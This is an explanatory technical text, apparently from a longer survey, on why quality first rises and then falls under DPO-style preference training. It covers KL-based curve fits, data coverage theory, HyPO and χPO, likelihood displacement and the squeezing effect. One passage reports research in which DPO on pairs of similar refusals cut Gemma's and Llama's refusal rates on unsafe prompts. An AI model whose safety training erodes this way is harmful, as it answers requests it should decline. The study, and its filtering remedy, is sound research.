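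Leaving out W₀ can badly distort the result. Suppose the true values are W₀ = 0.35, a = 0.119 and b = 0.05, and a researcher has noiseless measurements at d = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The true win rate peaks at 55% at 16 nats and falls to 53% at d = 6, a decline of 2 points. A least-squares fit without W₀ gives a = 0.375 and b = 0.164. The fitted curve peaks at 59% at 13 nats and falls to 48% at d = 6, a decline of 11 points.

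The slope of the formula becomes infinite as d approaches zero, and Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably does not hold there. They tried several other forms, but these fitted and extrapolated worse. Checkpoints from the first few updates should therefore have little influence on the fit.

### Why a good fit is not yet a law

Rafailov and colleagues found that the formula had half the root-mean-square error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic is symmetric about its peak, so the fitted quality must fall as quickly as it rose. In the worked example, the gain rises to 17 points in the first 4 nats and is still 12 points at 64 nats, so no symmetric curve can fit both the rise and the fall well.

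They also found that a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as the formula. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from using the square root rather than from the logarithm. The direct alignment data do not clearly favor Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning over their quadratic for best-of-n sampling.

The table shows why the two forms are hard to tell apart with such data. The quadratic is 0.105d − 0.013d², chosen to follow the worked example between d = 1 and d = 6. Gains are in percentage points.

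| d | KL (nats) | Gain, d(0.119 − 0.05 log d) | Gain, 0.105d − 0.013d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11.9 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 16.9 | 15.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| 6 | 36 | 17.6 | 16.2 |
| 8 | 64 | 12.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.9 | −25.0 |

Both curves peak near 16 nats, and up to d = 6 they differ by less than the standard error of a win rate on 256 prompts. At d = 10 they are 29 points apart. Either curve can summarize measurements around a peak, but a forecast beyond the measured range depends almost entirely on which curve the researcher chose.

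A law should predict results that did not go into the fit. Gao and colleagues proposed their best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, about 6 nats, and it then predicted results at 60,000 samples, about 10 nats. In their reinforcement learning experiments, they could hold the coefficient a fixed across reward-model sizes while b changed smoothly, which let them predict the peak score for different sizes. Rafailov and colleagues report how closely their curves fit, but they do not report a comparable prediction made in advance.

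Win rates must also lie between 0 and 1, unlike reward scores. With W₀ = 0.35, the curve in the worked example predicts a negative win rate beyond about 270 nats, so it must fail somewhere before that. Fitting the log-odds of the win rate would avoid impossible values, but it would not show that the curve has the right shape.

The formula has a peak whenever b is positive, even if quality in the data has only leveled off, so a fitted peak beyond the largest measured drift is not evidence of overoptimization. The peak's location is also sensitive to the constants because it depends exponentially on their ratio. With a fixed at 0.119, lowering b from 0.05 to 0.045 moves the peak from 16 to 27 nats, and raising b to 0.055 moves it to 10. In practice, errors in a and b partly offset each other, so it is better to estimate the uncertainty of d* directly, by resampling the prompts many times, refitting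 the curve each time and reporting the spread of d*. This does not measure variation between training runs, which requires more than one seed.

The constants also do not transfer easily between tasks. Total KL divergence tends to grow with response length, so quality that peaks at 16 nats for short summaries may peak at a different value for long chat answers.

### Curves from other methods and larger models

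Other researchers have found the same broad pattern with different methods and judges. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) plotted an average quality score against KL divergence for Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data. Standard DPO and IPO both overoptimized as the divergence grew, as did KTO, a method that learns from responses labeled individually as good or bad. The IPO result suggests that, although quality barely declined in the largest Pythia policies, this does not hold in every setting.

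Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Gemma 2 2B on the same dialogue data. They varied β and replaced GPT-4 with PairRM, a model that compares pairs of responses. According to them, quality commonly rises and then falls as the KL divergence grows in direct alignment algorithms.

Later experiments partly address two limitations of the Pythia experiments, which used small models and one seed per configuration. With Llama 3.2 3B, three seeds and a gold reward model as judge, Nguyen and colleagues found that quality under weakly regularized DPO peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. In 2026, Barla and colleagues reported that win rate rose and then fell under DPO for all their base models, which ranged from 7 to 34 billion parameters. They plotted win rate against epochs, so their results confirm the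 decline in larger models but don't test any formula in d.

These studies give much stronger evidence that quality rises and then falls than they do for any particular equation describing the curve. The peaks come at different points in training, and their heights can't be compared because the studies use different judges and baselines. The models are also far smaller than the largest ones now in use. The trend in the Pythia experiments suggests that larger models are less prone to overoptimization, but the newer results show that it still occurs in models with a few billion more parameters.

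### Zephyr and the harmless overfitting of pairs

An influential early chat model seemed to be evidence against the idea that long preference training is harmful. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B on example conversations and then applied DPO to UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with responses rated by GPT-4. After one epoch of DPO, the model classified every training pair correctly, a clear sign of overfitting, yet the strongest model was trained for three epochs.

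With one epoch each of SFT and DPO, the model scored 7.00 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, and won 86.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of single responses. The released model, with three epochs of DPO, scored 7.34 and 90.6%. The AlpacaEval figures have standard errors of 1.2 and 1.0 points, so the 4.5-point gain is unlikely to be sampling noise from the choice of prompts.

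This result shows that a policy can overfit its training pairs without its responses getting worse. Quality can also decline without such overfitting, as it often did in the Pythia runs before the policies had seen any pair twice. Perfect training accuracy is therefore a poor reason to stop a run.

Zephyr does not rule out overoptimization in that setting. Tunstall and colleagues did not plot quality against KL divergence, and the best model may still have been on the rising side of its curve after three epochs. When they trained the SFT model for more than one epoch, longer DPO training reduced performance. GPT-4 judged both benchmarks, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that it favors verbose responses, so if the policy's answers grew longer, the scores could hide some loss of quality.

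The number of updates does not explain why Zephyr differed from the Pythia runs. Both used a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, but Zephyr trained for about 6,000 updates of 32 pairs each, whereas many weakly regularized Pythia runs did best after about 180 updates of 128 pairs. Zephyr used β = 0.1, a stronger base model and a broader task, and any of these could have delayed its peak.

Barla and colleagues' experiments are a closer comparison because they also used UltraFeedback and β = 0.1, and one of the starting models was an SFT model released by the Zephyr team. Their DPO win rates rose for the first few epochs and then fell. They trained small adapters instead of the whole network, used a learning rate 20 times higher and had a different judge, so the experiments do not isolate the cause of the difference. But a number of epochs that helps one run may hurt another, even with the same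 data and β.

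## First cause: preference data cover few of the possible responses

Quality falls past its peak partly because the policy can move probability to responses about which the training pairs contain no information. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10²³⁵ different 50-token responses to each prompt, and a preference dataset often contains only two of them. Direct alignment losses barely constrain the probabilities of the rest, and the restraint built into these losses weakens as the policy drifts.

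### What the loss leaves undetermined

Rafailov and colleagues make this precise with some linear algebra. Describe a policy by a vector w that has one entry, log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), for every possible prompt and response. For training pair i, let the query vector q_i have +1 in the entry of the chosen response, −1 in the entry of the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. The margin of the pair is then β · (q_i · w), and the total loss is

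Σ_i g(β · (q_i · w)).

Stacking the query vectors as rows gives a matrix Q. Its null space consists of the changes u for which Qu = 0, and adding such a change to w leaves every margin, and therefore the loss, the same. The null space is huge because Q has only one row per pair but one column per possible response. It contains any change to the entry of a response that is in no pair, and any change that lowers the entries of all the dataset responses to a prompt by the same amount.

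Probabilities must add up to one, so lowering the probabilities of all the dataset responses to a prompt must raise the probabilities of some unseen responses. Suppose the dataset responses have total probability P. Multiplying each of their probabilities by e^(−c) leaves every margin, and therefore the loss, unchanged. It also frees a probability of P(1 − e^(−c)), which can go to unseen responses in any proportions. If one policy minimizes the loss, infinitely many others do too, and some of them almost never write a response from the dataset.

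Rafailov and colleagues' smallest example has three possible responses and two conflicting pairs. In one pair y₁ beats y₂, and in the other y₂ beats y₁. The DPO loss is log(1 + e^(−m)) + log(1 + e^m), which is lowest at m = 0. If the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, every policy that also does so is optimal. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) therefore both minimize the loss, although y₃ may be the best response or the worst. (Strictly, the second policy is a limit, because the log-ratios are undefined at zero probability, but (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) reaches the minimum exactly.)

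Rafailov and colleagues use conflicting preferences to ensure that the null space includes a change confined to dataset responses. But such a change always exists for pairs that share a prompt, because the log-probabilities of both responses can fall by the same amount. Conflicting preferences also matter because DPO has no minimizer without them. If the labels never disagree, a wider margin always lowers the loss.

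The argument treats the probability of each response as a separate number, but a neural network shares its weights across all responses. Training also starts at the reference model and follows the gradient from there. The null space shows which policies the loss permits, but finding out which of them training reaches requires an experiment.

Rafailov and colleagues ran a small experiment on a tree in which the policy makes three successive choices among three actions. This gives 27 possible sequences, few enough to track the probability of every one. They trained a small recurrent network to imitate three of the sequences, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC to a single pair in which one of the three was chosen over another. All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data, and most of it went to a few of them. The trend was similar at β = 0.01, 0.1 and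 0.5. In one DPO run the chosen sequence kept much of its probability, but results varied between repeated runs, as expected if the loss doesn't determine a unique solution. A single pair is a deliberately extreme case, so the experiment is better evidence that networks can drift in this way than of how far a language model would drift.

### Regularization that works only near the start

Direct alignment losses do restrain the policy near the reference model, through the squared term in the expansion around a zero margin. If ρ is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so that m = βρ, the average loss near ρ = 0 for a smooth g is approximately

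g(0) + g′(0) · β · E[ρ] + ½ · g″(0) · β² · E[ρ²].

Near ρ = 0, the expected DPO loss is approximately 0.693 − (β/2) · E[ρ] + (β²/8) · E[ρ²]. Tang and colleagues show that, for a loss g(βρ), the ratio |g″(0)/g′(0)| determines the relative strength of the squared term. The ratio is 1/2 for DPO and 1 for IPO with a target margin of 1, so early in training DPO needs twice the β to give the squared term the same relative strength. SLiC's hinge loss is linear near zero, so it has no squared term.

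For DPO, the approximation soon becomes inaccurate as the margin grows. It is lowest at a margin of 2, where the slopes of its linear and squared terms cancel, so a policy trained on it would stop increasing the margin there. The real loss keeps falling, and at a margin of 3 it is 0.049, while the approximation gives 0.318.

The squared term matches the KL penalty in RLHF only on the policy's own responses, and comparing the gradients shows why. Let ℓ(y) be log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and let ∇ be the gradient with respect to the policy's weights. The KL gradient is

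∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[ℓ · ∇log π],

where the subscript gives the distribution that the responses come from. If both responses in each pair come independently from a distribution μ, the gradient of the squared term is

∇ ½E_μ[ρ²] = 2 · E_μ[ℓ · ∇log π] − 2 · E_μ[ℓ] · E_μ[∇log π].

When μ is the current policy, E_μ[∇log π] is zero because probabilities always add up to one. What remains is twice the KL gradient. When μ is the reference model, E_μ[ℓ] equals −KL(π_ref‖π), and the gradient becomes

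2 · E_ref[ℓ · ∇log π] + 2 · KL(π_ref‖π) · E_ref[∇log π].

Nguyen and colleagues point out that, because training moves against this gradient, the last part lowers the probability of responses that the reference model tends to write, and does so more strongly the further the policy has drifted. The other part regularizes only the reference model's own responses. Together, the two parts pull the log-ratios of those responses toward each other, not toward zero.

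For example, suppose the reference model writes A and B with probability 0.495 each and C with probability 0.01, and the policy has drifted to probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The KL divergence is 3.2 nats. A and B have the same log-ratio, −1.6, so the squared penalty is zero on any pair without C, and 98% of pairs from the reference model are of this kind. Averaged over all pairs from the reference model, the penalty pushes C's logit down only one-sixteenth as hard as it would on pairs from the current policy.

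Tang and colleagues demonstrate the mismatch with a reference distribution made of three normal curves and a policy that is a sideways-shifted copy of it. The squared penalty has several minima, some far from a shift of zero, so reducing it can leave the policy with a large KL divergence. They also tracked both quantities while training summarization models. With a large β, the penalty rose from about 0.03 to 3 as the KL divergence rose from about 0.3 to 32 nats. With a small β, the penalty grew quickly and its relation to the KL divergence became much weaker.

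The mismatch can occur even without unseen responses. Nguyen and colleagues studied a problem with four actions, each with a probability of at least 0.1 under the reference model. They compared the directions of the squared penalty's gradient and the KL gradient at the optimal policies for different values of β. The directions nearly agreed when β was large, but the agreement fell quickly as β shrank, and the gradients could point in partly opposite directions. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy nearly always picks the best action. A KL penalty would then raise the probability of the second-best action, while the squared penalty lowers it and mostly raises the probabilities of the two worst. Nguyen and colleagues' method, IS-DPO, reweights the pairs to correct for this mismatch.

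A small β may also be risky for a reason that Rafailov and colleagues take from offline reinforcement learning. They interpret a policy's logits as estimates of how good each next token is, including everything that could follow it. On this reading, the value of an unfinished response is

β · log Σ_t π_ref(t) · exp(A(t)/β),

where A(t) is the estimated reward from adding token t and continuing. With a large β this is close to the reference model's average, and with a small β it is close to the maximum. Suppose two familiar tokens have an estimate of 0, and an unseen token with a reference probability of 0.01 has a mistaken estimate of 1. The value is 0.02 at β = 1, 0.54 at β = 0.1 and 0.95 at β = 0.01, so a single error about an unseen token can come to dominate the estimate. Rafailov and colleagues did not test this account separately from their other explanations.

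### Measuring coverage

Theorists measure how well a dataset covers a policy by comparing the policy's probabilities with those of the distribution that produced the data. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, assume that the reference model wrote the responses in the pairs, and define the coverage coefficient of a policy as

C(π) = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

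C(π) equals 1 for the reference model and grows when a policy favors responses that are rare in the data. The single-policy coefficient is C(π) for one policy that a developer would like to match. The all-policy coefficient is the largest C(π) among all policies the model could represent. The table continues the example with A, B and C.

| Policy | A | B | C | KL (nats) | C(π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
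| Reference model | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| Prefers A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Drifted | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 3.2 | 64 |
| Always writes C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.6 | 100 |

If A is the best response, the policy that prefers A is a sensible one to match. Its single-policy coefficient is 1.7, while the all-policy coefficient is 100. In typical guarantees, the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the coefficient, so a method that depends on all-policy coverage needs about 60 times as many pairs here as one that depends only on single-policy coverage. The difference is far larger for language models. If a response has a log-probability of −50 under the reference model and some policy always produces it, the all-policy coefficient is at least e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

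A modest KL divergence does not imply good coverage. A policy that writes that same response 10% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference model has a KL divergence of only about 4.7 nats, but a coverage coefficient of about 5 × 10¹⁹. This is why Huang and colleagues consider a KL penalty too weak to prevent overoptimization.

### Why sampling from the policy helps

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses coverage to distinguish DPO and IPO from RLHF. All three learn from a fixed set of pairs, but RLHF also samples from the policy during training. Song and colleagues measure coverage by the largest value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) instead of the average. Global coverage requires this ratio to stay below some constant for every policy, while local coverage requires this only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

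"The Importance of Online Data" (Song et al., 2024) proves that without global coverage, DPO can fail badly even if its implicit reward is accurate on the reference model's responses. In the proof, the reference model can produce y₁ and y₂ but never y₃. If the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ are both lower than the optimal policy's by a small amount δ, the margin between them is still correct, but both probabilities shrink by a factor of e^(−δ/β), and y₃ gets the remaining probability. With β = 0.1, an error of δ = 0.01 gives y₃ a probability of 10%, and δ = 0.1 gives it 63%. The KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, so the RLHF objective is minus infinity. IPO fails in the same way, because its loss fixes the ratio of the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ but not their sum.

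Minus infinity overstates the practical damage, since it comes entirely from the KL term. Song and colleagues assume that true rewards are bounded, so a policy that writes y₃ 10% of the time can lose at most about a tenth of the reward range. Language models also never give a response exactly zero probability. The proof rules out a guarantee for DPO, but it does not show that training will produce the bad policy.

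RLHF needs only local coverage if the reward model's scores are bounded. If the scores lie between −R and R, the optimal policy's log-ratios, and therefore its KL divergence, cannot exceed 2R/β. If the reward model's score for y₃ were unbounded, RLHF would fail just as DPO does. Developers can prevent this by clipping or normalizing the scores, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural bound.

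For both methods, Song and colleagues bound the shortfall from the optimal policy by the product of a constant, the coverage coefficient and √ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the reward on the reference model's responses. The local coefficient is never larger than the global one, so the guarantee for RLHF is never worse, but it may still be weak. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, local coverage has to hold for every policy within 20 nats of the reference model, and the earlier example shows how large the ratio can become at less than 5 nats. Song and colleagues acknowledge that errors can grow exponentially even when the KL divergence is bounded. The theorem is therefore consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that RLHF overoptimizes too.

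### HyPO: DPO with a KL penalty on the policy's own samples

Song and colleagues' algorithm, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), adds the missing penalty to DPO. It minimizes

DPO loss + λ · KL(π‖π_ref).

At each step, the algorithm computes the DPO loss on a batch of pairs, then samples two responses per prompt from the current policy and uses their log-ratios to estimate the gradient of the KL term. The sampled responses need no labels or reward model.

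Song and colleagues trained Pythia models for one epoch on the TL;DR summarization data, with β = 0.05 for both methods and three seeds each. GPT-4 judged 600 summaries.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO drifted less than DPO and won more often. The gain is clear for the larger model, but for the smaller one it is only about twice its standard error across seeds. HyPO also kept the KL divergence lower when Song and colleagues trained the larger model for five epochs. But they report win rates for only one value of β. DPO with a larger β or fewer steps would also have drifted less, and might have done as well. Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence would show whether HyPO wins more often for the same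 amount of drift or only because it drifts less.

They also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback, updating only its last four layers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-controlled win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. In this experiment HyPO had a length penalty that DPO lacked, so the KL term may not explain all of the improvement over DPO. HyPO took 18 hours per epoch, compared with 3 for DPO.

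HyPO's win rate in summarization remained below published results for RLHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. Song and colleagues conclude that coverage may not fully explain RLHF's advantage and suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better.

### Coverage through shared features

A dataset can be informative about responses it doesn't contain. Song and colleagues illustrate this with a policy whose logits are linear in two features of a response. Let the features be (1, 0) for y₁, (½, ½) for y₂ and (0, 1) for y₃, and let the true reward be the first feature plus 10 times the second. (Their printed example swaps these weights, which would make y₃, the unseen response, the worst.) The rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. Pairs that compare only y₁ and y₂ show that y₂ is better by 4.5, and linearity implies that y₃ is better than y₂ by the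 same amount. DPO can therefore correctly raise the probability of y₃ while lowering the probabilities of both responses in the data.

In a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, Song and colleagues generated 10,000 preference pairs from only half of the responses. Both DPO and reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, which was in the other half. The researchers then removed the shared features, so that learning about one response gave no information about any other. With 500 responses and pairs from half of them, DPO still raised the average probability of the unseen responses, although their rewards were random.

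Real language models fall between these cases. They generalize from one text to another, so counting the responses in a dataset understates how much it covers. But whether probability then moves to good or bad unseen responses depends on how well the implicit reward generalizes, and it can generalize badly even when coverage is complete.

### Missing information or wasteful algorithms

Huang and colleagues ask whether offline overoptimization happens because the pairs lack the necessary information or because existing algorithms use them badly. A better loss could prevent the decline with the same pairs only if the algorithms are at fault, whereas developers have to collect more data if information is missing.

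Missing information limits what offline training can achieve. People in two possible worlds could give identical labels to every pair in the dataset, even though an unseen response is excellent in one world and terrible in the other. If nothing else distinguishes the worlds, no offline algorithm can choose correctly in both. Online training can, because it collects feedback on that response, and Huang and colleagues note that online methods reduce overoptimization. They also consider preferences that do not follow a single reward, such as cycles. The goal is then a policy that no other policy beats on average, and they prove that no offline algorithm can guarantee finding one from single-policy coverage alone.

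The same two worlds show why the decline is avoidable in principle. An algorithm can avoid the unseen response and choose among the covered ones, which is safe in both worlds. It may miss an excellent response, but it need not end up worse than the reference model. This approach, called pessimism, treats a reward as low when the data leave it uncertain.

Huang and colleagues prove that a practical loss can achieve this. Their method χPO, a small modification of DPO, produces a policy π̂ whose expected true reward J satisfies, up to constants,

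J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ K · √(C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, for a suitable β. Here π* is any policy that the developer would like to match, n is the number of pairs, |Π| is the number of policies that the model can represent, and K depends on the range of the rewards. Only the coverage of π* matters, so poorly covered alternatives do no harm. Huang and colleagues also construct an example in which no value of β lets DPO do comparably well, because each one either permits overoptimization or holds the policy too close to the reference model. Since both methods receive the same pairs, the difference must come from the algorithm.

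The theorem makes the strong assumptions that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reference model generated the responses, and the implicit rewards are bounded. K also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. With a range of 5, it includes a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a developer cannot use the bound to estimate how many pairs a real run needs. Barla and colleagues have since removed the assumption about the source of the responses. Their guarantee depends only on single-policy coverage and does not require knowing which distribution produced the responses, but they prove it only for finite sets of prompts and responses whose probabilities can all vary freely.

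Some recent experiments also favor the algorithmic explanation. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, studied why iterative DPO, which repeatedly collects new pairs during training, usually beats offline DPO. In controlled experiments, a key factor was the explicit preference model that labels the new pairs. Zhang therefore trains such a model first, then uses its predicted probabilities to train the policy offline, which achieves some of iterative DPO's advantage with a fixed dataset. This suggests that ordinary DPO doesn't use all the useful information in the pairs. However, the preference model comes from a separate class of language models, so part of the benefit could come from knowledge those models gained in their own pretraining.

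## Second cause: training lowers the probability of preferred responses

DPO often lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses even as its loss improves, because the loss depends on their probability relative to the rejected ones. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Its effect on quality depends on which other responses gain the lost probability.

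### How both log-probabilities can fall

Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x) with respect to the model's weights. One DPO step with learning rate η changes the weights by ηβσ(−m) · (g_w − g_l). For a small step, the two log-probabilities therefore change by about

- chosen: ηβσ(−m) · (‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l)
- rejected: ηβσ(−m) · (g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

The gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities changes in proportion to ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, so the step widens the gap. But the chosen response loses probability whenever g_w·g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖². This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is longer. For example, if g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), the chosen log-probability falls by 1 unit and the rejected one by 3, so the gap grows by 2.

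A one-word answer shows where the probability can go. A language model turns the prompt into a hidden vector, and the logit of each possible next token is the product of that vector with the token's own vector, its unembedding. Suppose the unembeddings have a single coordinate that measures how negative a word is, with No at 1, Never at 2 and Yes at −1. Training the model to prefer No to Never moves the hidden vector in the direction of No minus Never, which is −1. A step of size 1 has these effects:

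| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Never (rejected) | −2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Yes | +1 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

Training made "No" 46 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, which lowered the loss. But "No" itself became less likely, and most of the probability it lost went to the opposite answer, "Yes".

Razin and colleagues found this in real models. Their prompts were questions about whether the model agrees with a statement. They fine-tuned each model for one epoch on the preferred one-token answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

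| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen probability | Notable gains by tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None |

The fall in the last row is the largest but is harmless, because the probability went to other spellings of "yes". Razin and colleagues call this kind of displacement benign, and call it catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse responses. Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between training examples or the SFT phase. These factors may make it worse, but displacement occurred here with one prompt and one-token answers. It also occurred in base models without SFT, and with IPO in place of DPO.

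### Finding the pairs responsible

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues analyze a simplified model in which training can adjust every hidden vector directly. The chosen response tends to lose more probability when its hidden vectors align with those of the rejected response. From this they derive the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²,

where H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden vectors that the model produces along each response. The score has the same form as the gradient condition above, and computing it takes one forward pass over the dataset.

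To test the score, Razin and colleagues trained models on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The chosen responses lost more probability in higher-scoring subsets and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. Two simpler measures, edit distance and the similarity of the final hidden vectors, did not predict displacement. The raw score partly reflects length, because nearly all inner products of hidden vectors are positive in current models, and pairs with a long rejected response therefore tend to score high. For filtering, they use a length-normalized version.

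In their safety experiment, training on pairs of similar responses made models less likely to refuse unsafe prompts. They sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from Gemma 2B IT or Llama 3 8B Instruct, labeled refusals as preferred over non-refusals, and broke ties with a reward model. Both models already refused most prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on test prompts. Lowering the probability of one refusal had made refusals in general less likely. The responses came from the models themselves, so sampling pairs from the initial policy does not prevent displacement.

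Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop, and raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term to the loss did. This filter discards 95% of the pairs. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. DPO also worked without filtering when trained on a different set of pairs, which used human-labeled responses from a variety of models.

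### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another way chosen responses can lose probability, which comes from the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. A gradient step that lowers one token's probability raises the logit of each other token in proportion to that other token's current probability. The most likely of these tokens therefore gains the most, and the rest can lose probability even though their logits have risen.

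In this example, the logits can change freely and the step size is 1.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.890 | 0.743 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.087 | 0.198 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Lowering the probability of the unlikely token D squeezes probability into A, and B loses over 40% of its probability even though the update doesn't directly target it. Lowering the probability of the likely token A instead raises the probability of all the other tokens. Ren and Sutherland therefore expect more squeezing when the rejected responses come from people or other models, because the policy often assigns such responses low probability.

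The example leaves out DPO's upward push on the chosen response. While the two responses share a prefix, this push cancels the squeeze, and only the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens change. After the responses diverge, nothing offsets the downward push on the rejected response's tokens, and the model's shared weights can spread its effects to other texts.

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs and tracked the probabilities of many kinds of response. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected ones and rephrasings of both all became less likely. To find out what became more likely, they took the model's most likely next token at every position along the chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. This rise shows that the model's predictions were becoming more concentrated,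 though the model would not necessarily write these tokens in sequence. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration could explain why some models start repeating phrases.

Their remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, to raise the probability of the rejected ones. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with the standard pipeline before DPO, 69% after four epochs of DPO and 67% after six. With Claude as the judge, it won 47%, 60% and 54%. The method thus starts from a slightly worse model, and the size of its later advantage depends heavily on the judge.

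Later papers refine this account. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that still produce a large gradient when the loss on the pair is already small. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes squeezing from a joint decline in the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses, and from "valley collapse", in which responses that were already unlikely lose a disproportionate amount of probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, so the problem may also occur outside direct alignment.

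### The 3D-Properties analysis

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The gradient for the rejected response is π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x) times as large as the one for the chosen response. For example, if the chosen response has probability 0.1 and the rejected one 0.001, it is 100 times as large. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, its gradient grows without limit and the chosen response's gradient vanishes. Yan and colleagues name three consequences: the likelihood of rejected responses drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing them, and probability disperses to unseen responses.

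The imbalance arises partly because the gradients are taken with respect to probabilities. With respect to log-probabilities, the gradients for the two responses have equal size, βσ(−m). A small probability has a large gradient because a tiny absolute change in it is a large change in its logarithm. The analysis therefore does not show that updates to the weights explode or that the chosen response stops influencing them, since both depend on g_w and g_l.

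The predicted sequence appeared in a small network with four prompts and ten responses. The probability of the chosen responses first rose and then fell, while that of the two unseen responses rose. Training repeated the same few pairs for hundreds of epochs, which exaggerates the effect compared with ordinary training.

Yan and colleagues also trained Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems, with GPT-4 grading the solutions. Before DPO, 32.2% of the 13-billion-parameter model's solutions got full marks. This rose to 37.1% when both responses in each pair came from the policy, and fell to 26.8% when neither did. The difference was much smaller for the 33-billion-parameter model, which started at 44.5% and reached 47.5% with both responses from the policy and 46.6% with neither. The rejected responses lost likelihood most slowly when both came from the policy, as the theory predicts. But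 the rejected responses from outside the policy came from a weaker model, so the pairs also differed in how informative they were.

### Why some decline is expected

A fall in the log-probability of chosen responses can also be a normal part of learning. After SFT on these responses, their average log-ratio approximates the negative of the forward KL divergence, so it falls as the policy drifts from the reference model. *From r to Q* (2024) therefore argues that chosen responses should lose probability during DPO. In an experiment with Pythia 2.8B, their implicit rewards fell when SFT came before DPO and stayed above zero without SFT.

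In later experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates at first rose as the chosen responses lost probability, and they concluded that some decline may even be necessary. If a policy learns to give more probability to responses better than those in the dataset, it has to give less to others, which may include the chosen ones.

This argument explains why a decline need not be alarming, but some declines may still be harmful. An SFT model only approximates the distribution of its training data, so the chosen responses can still gain probability, as they did in Razin and colleagues' low-scoring subsets. The forward KL divergence also doesn't show which responses gain probability. *From r to Q* itself warns that DPO lowers the likelihood of all the data in favor of "extrapolated responses", and that this could cause overfitting.

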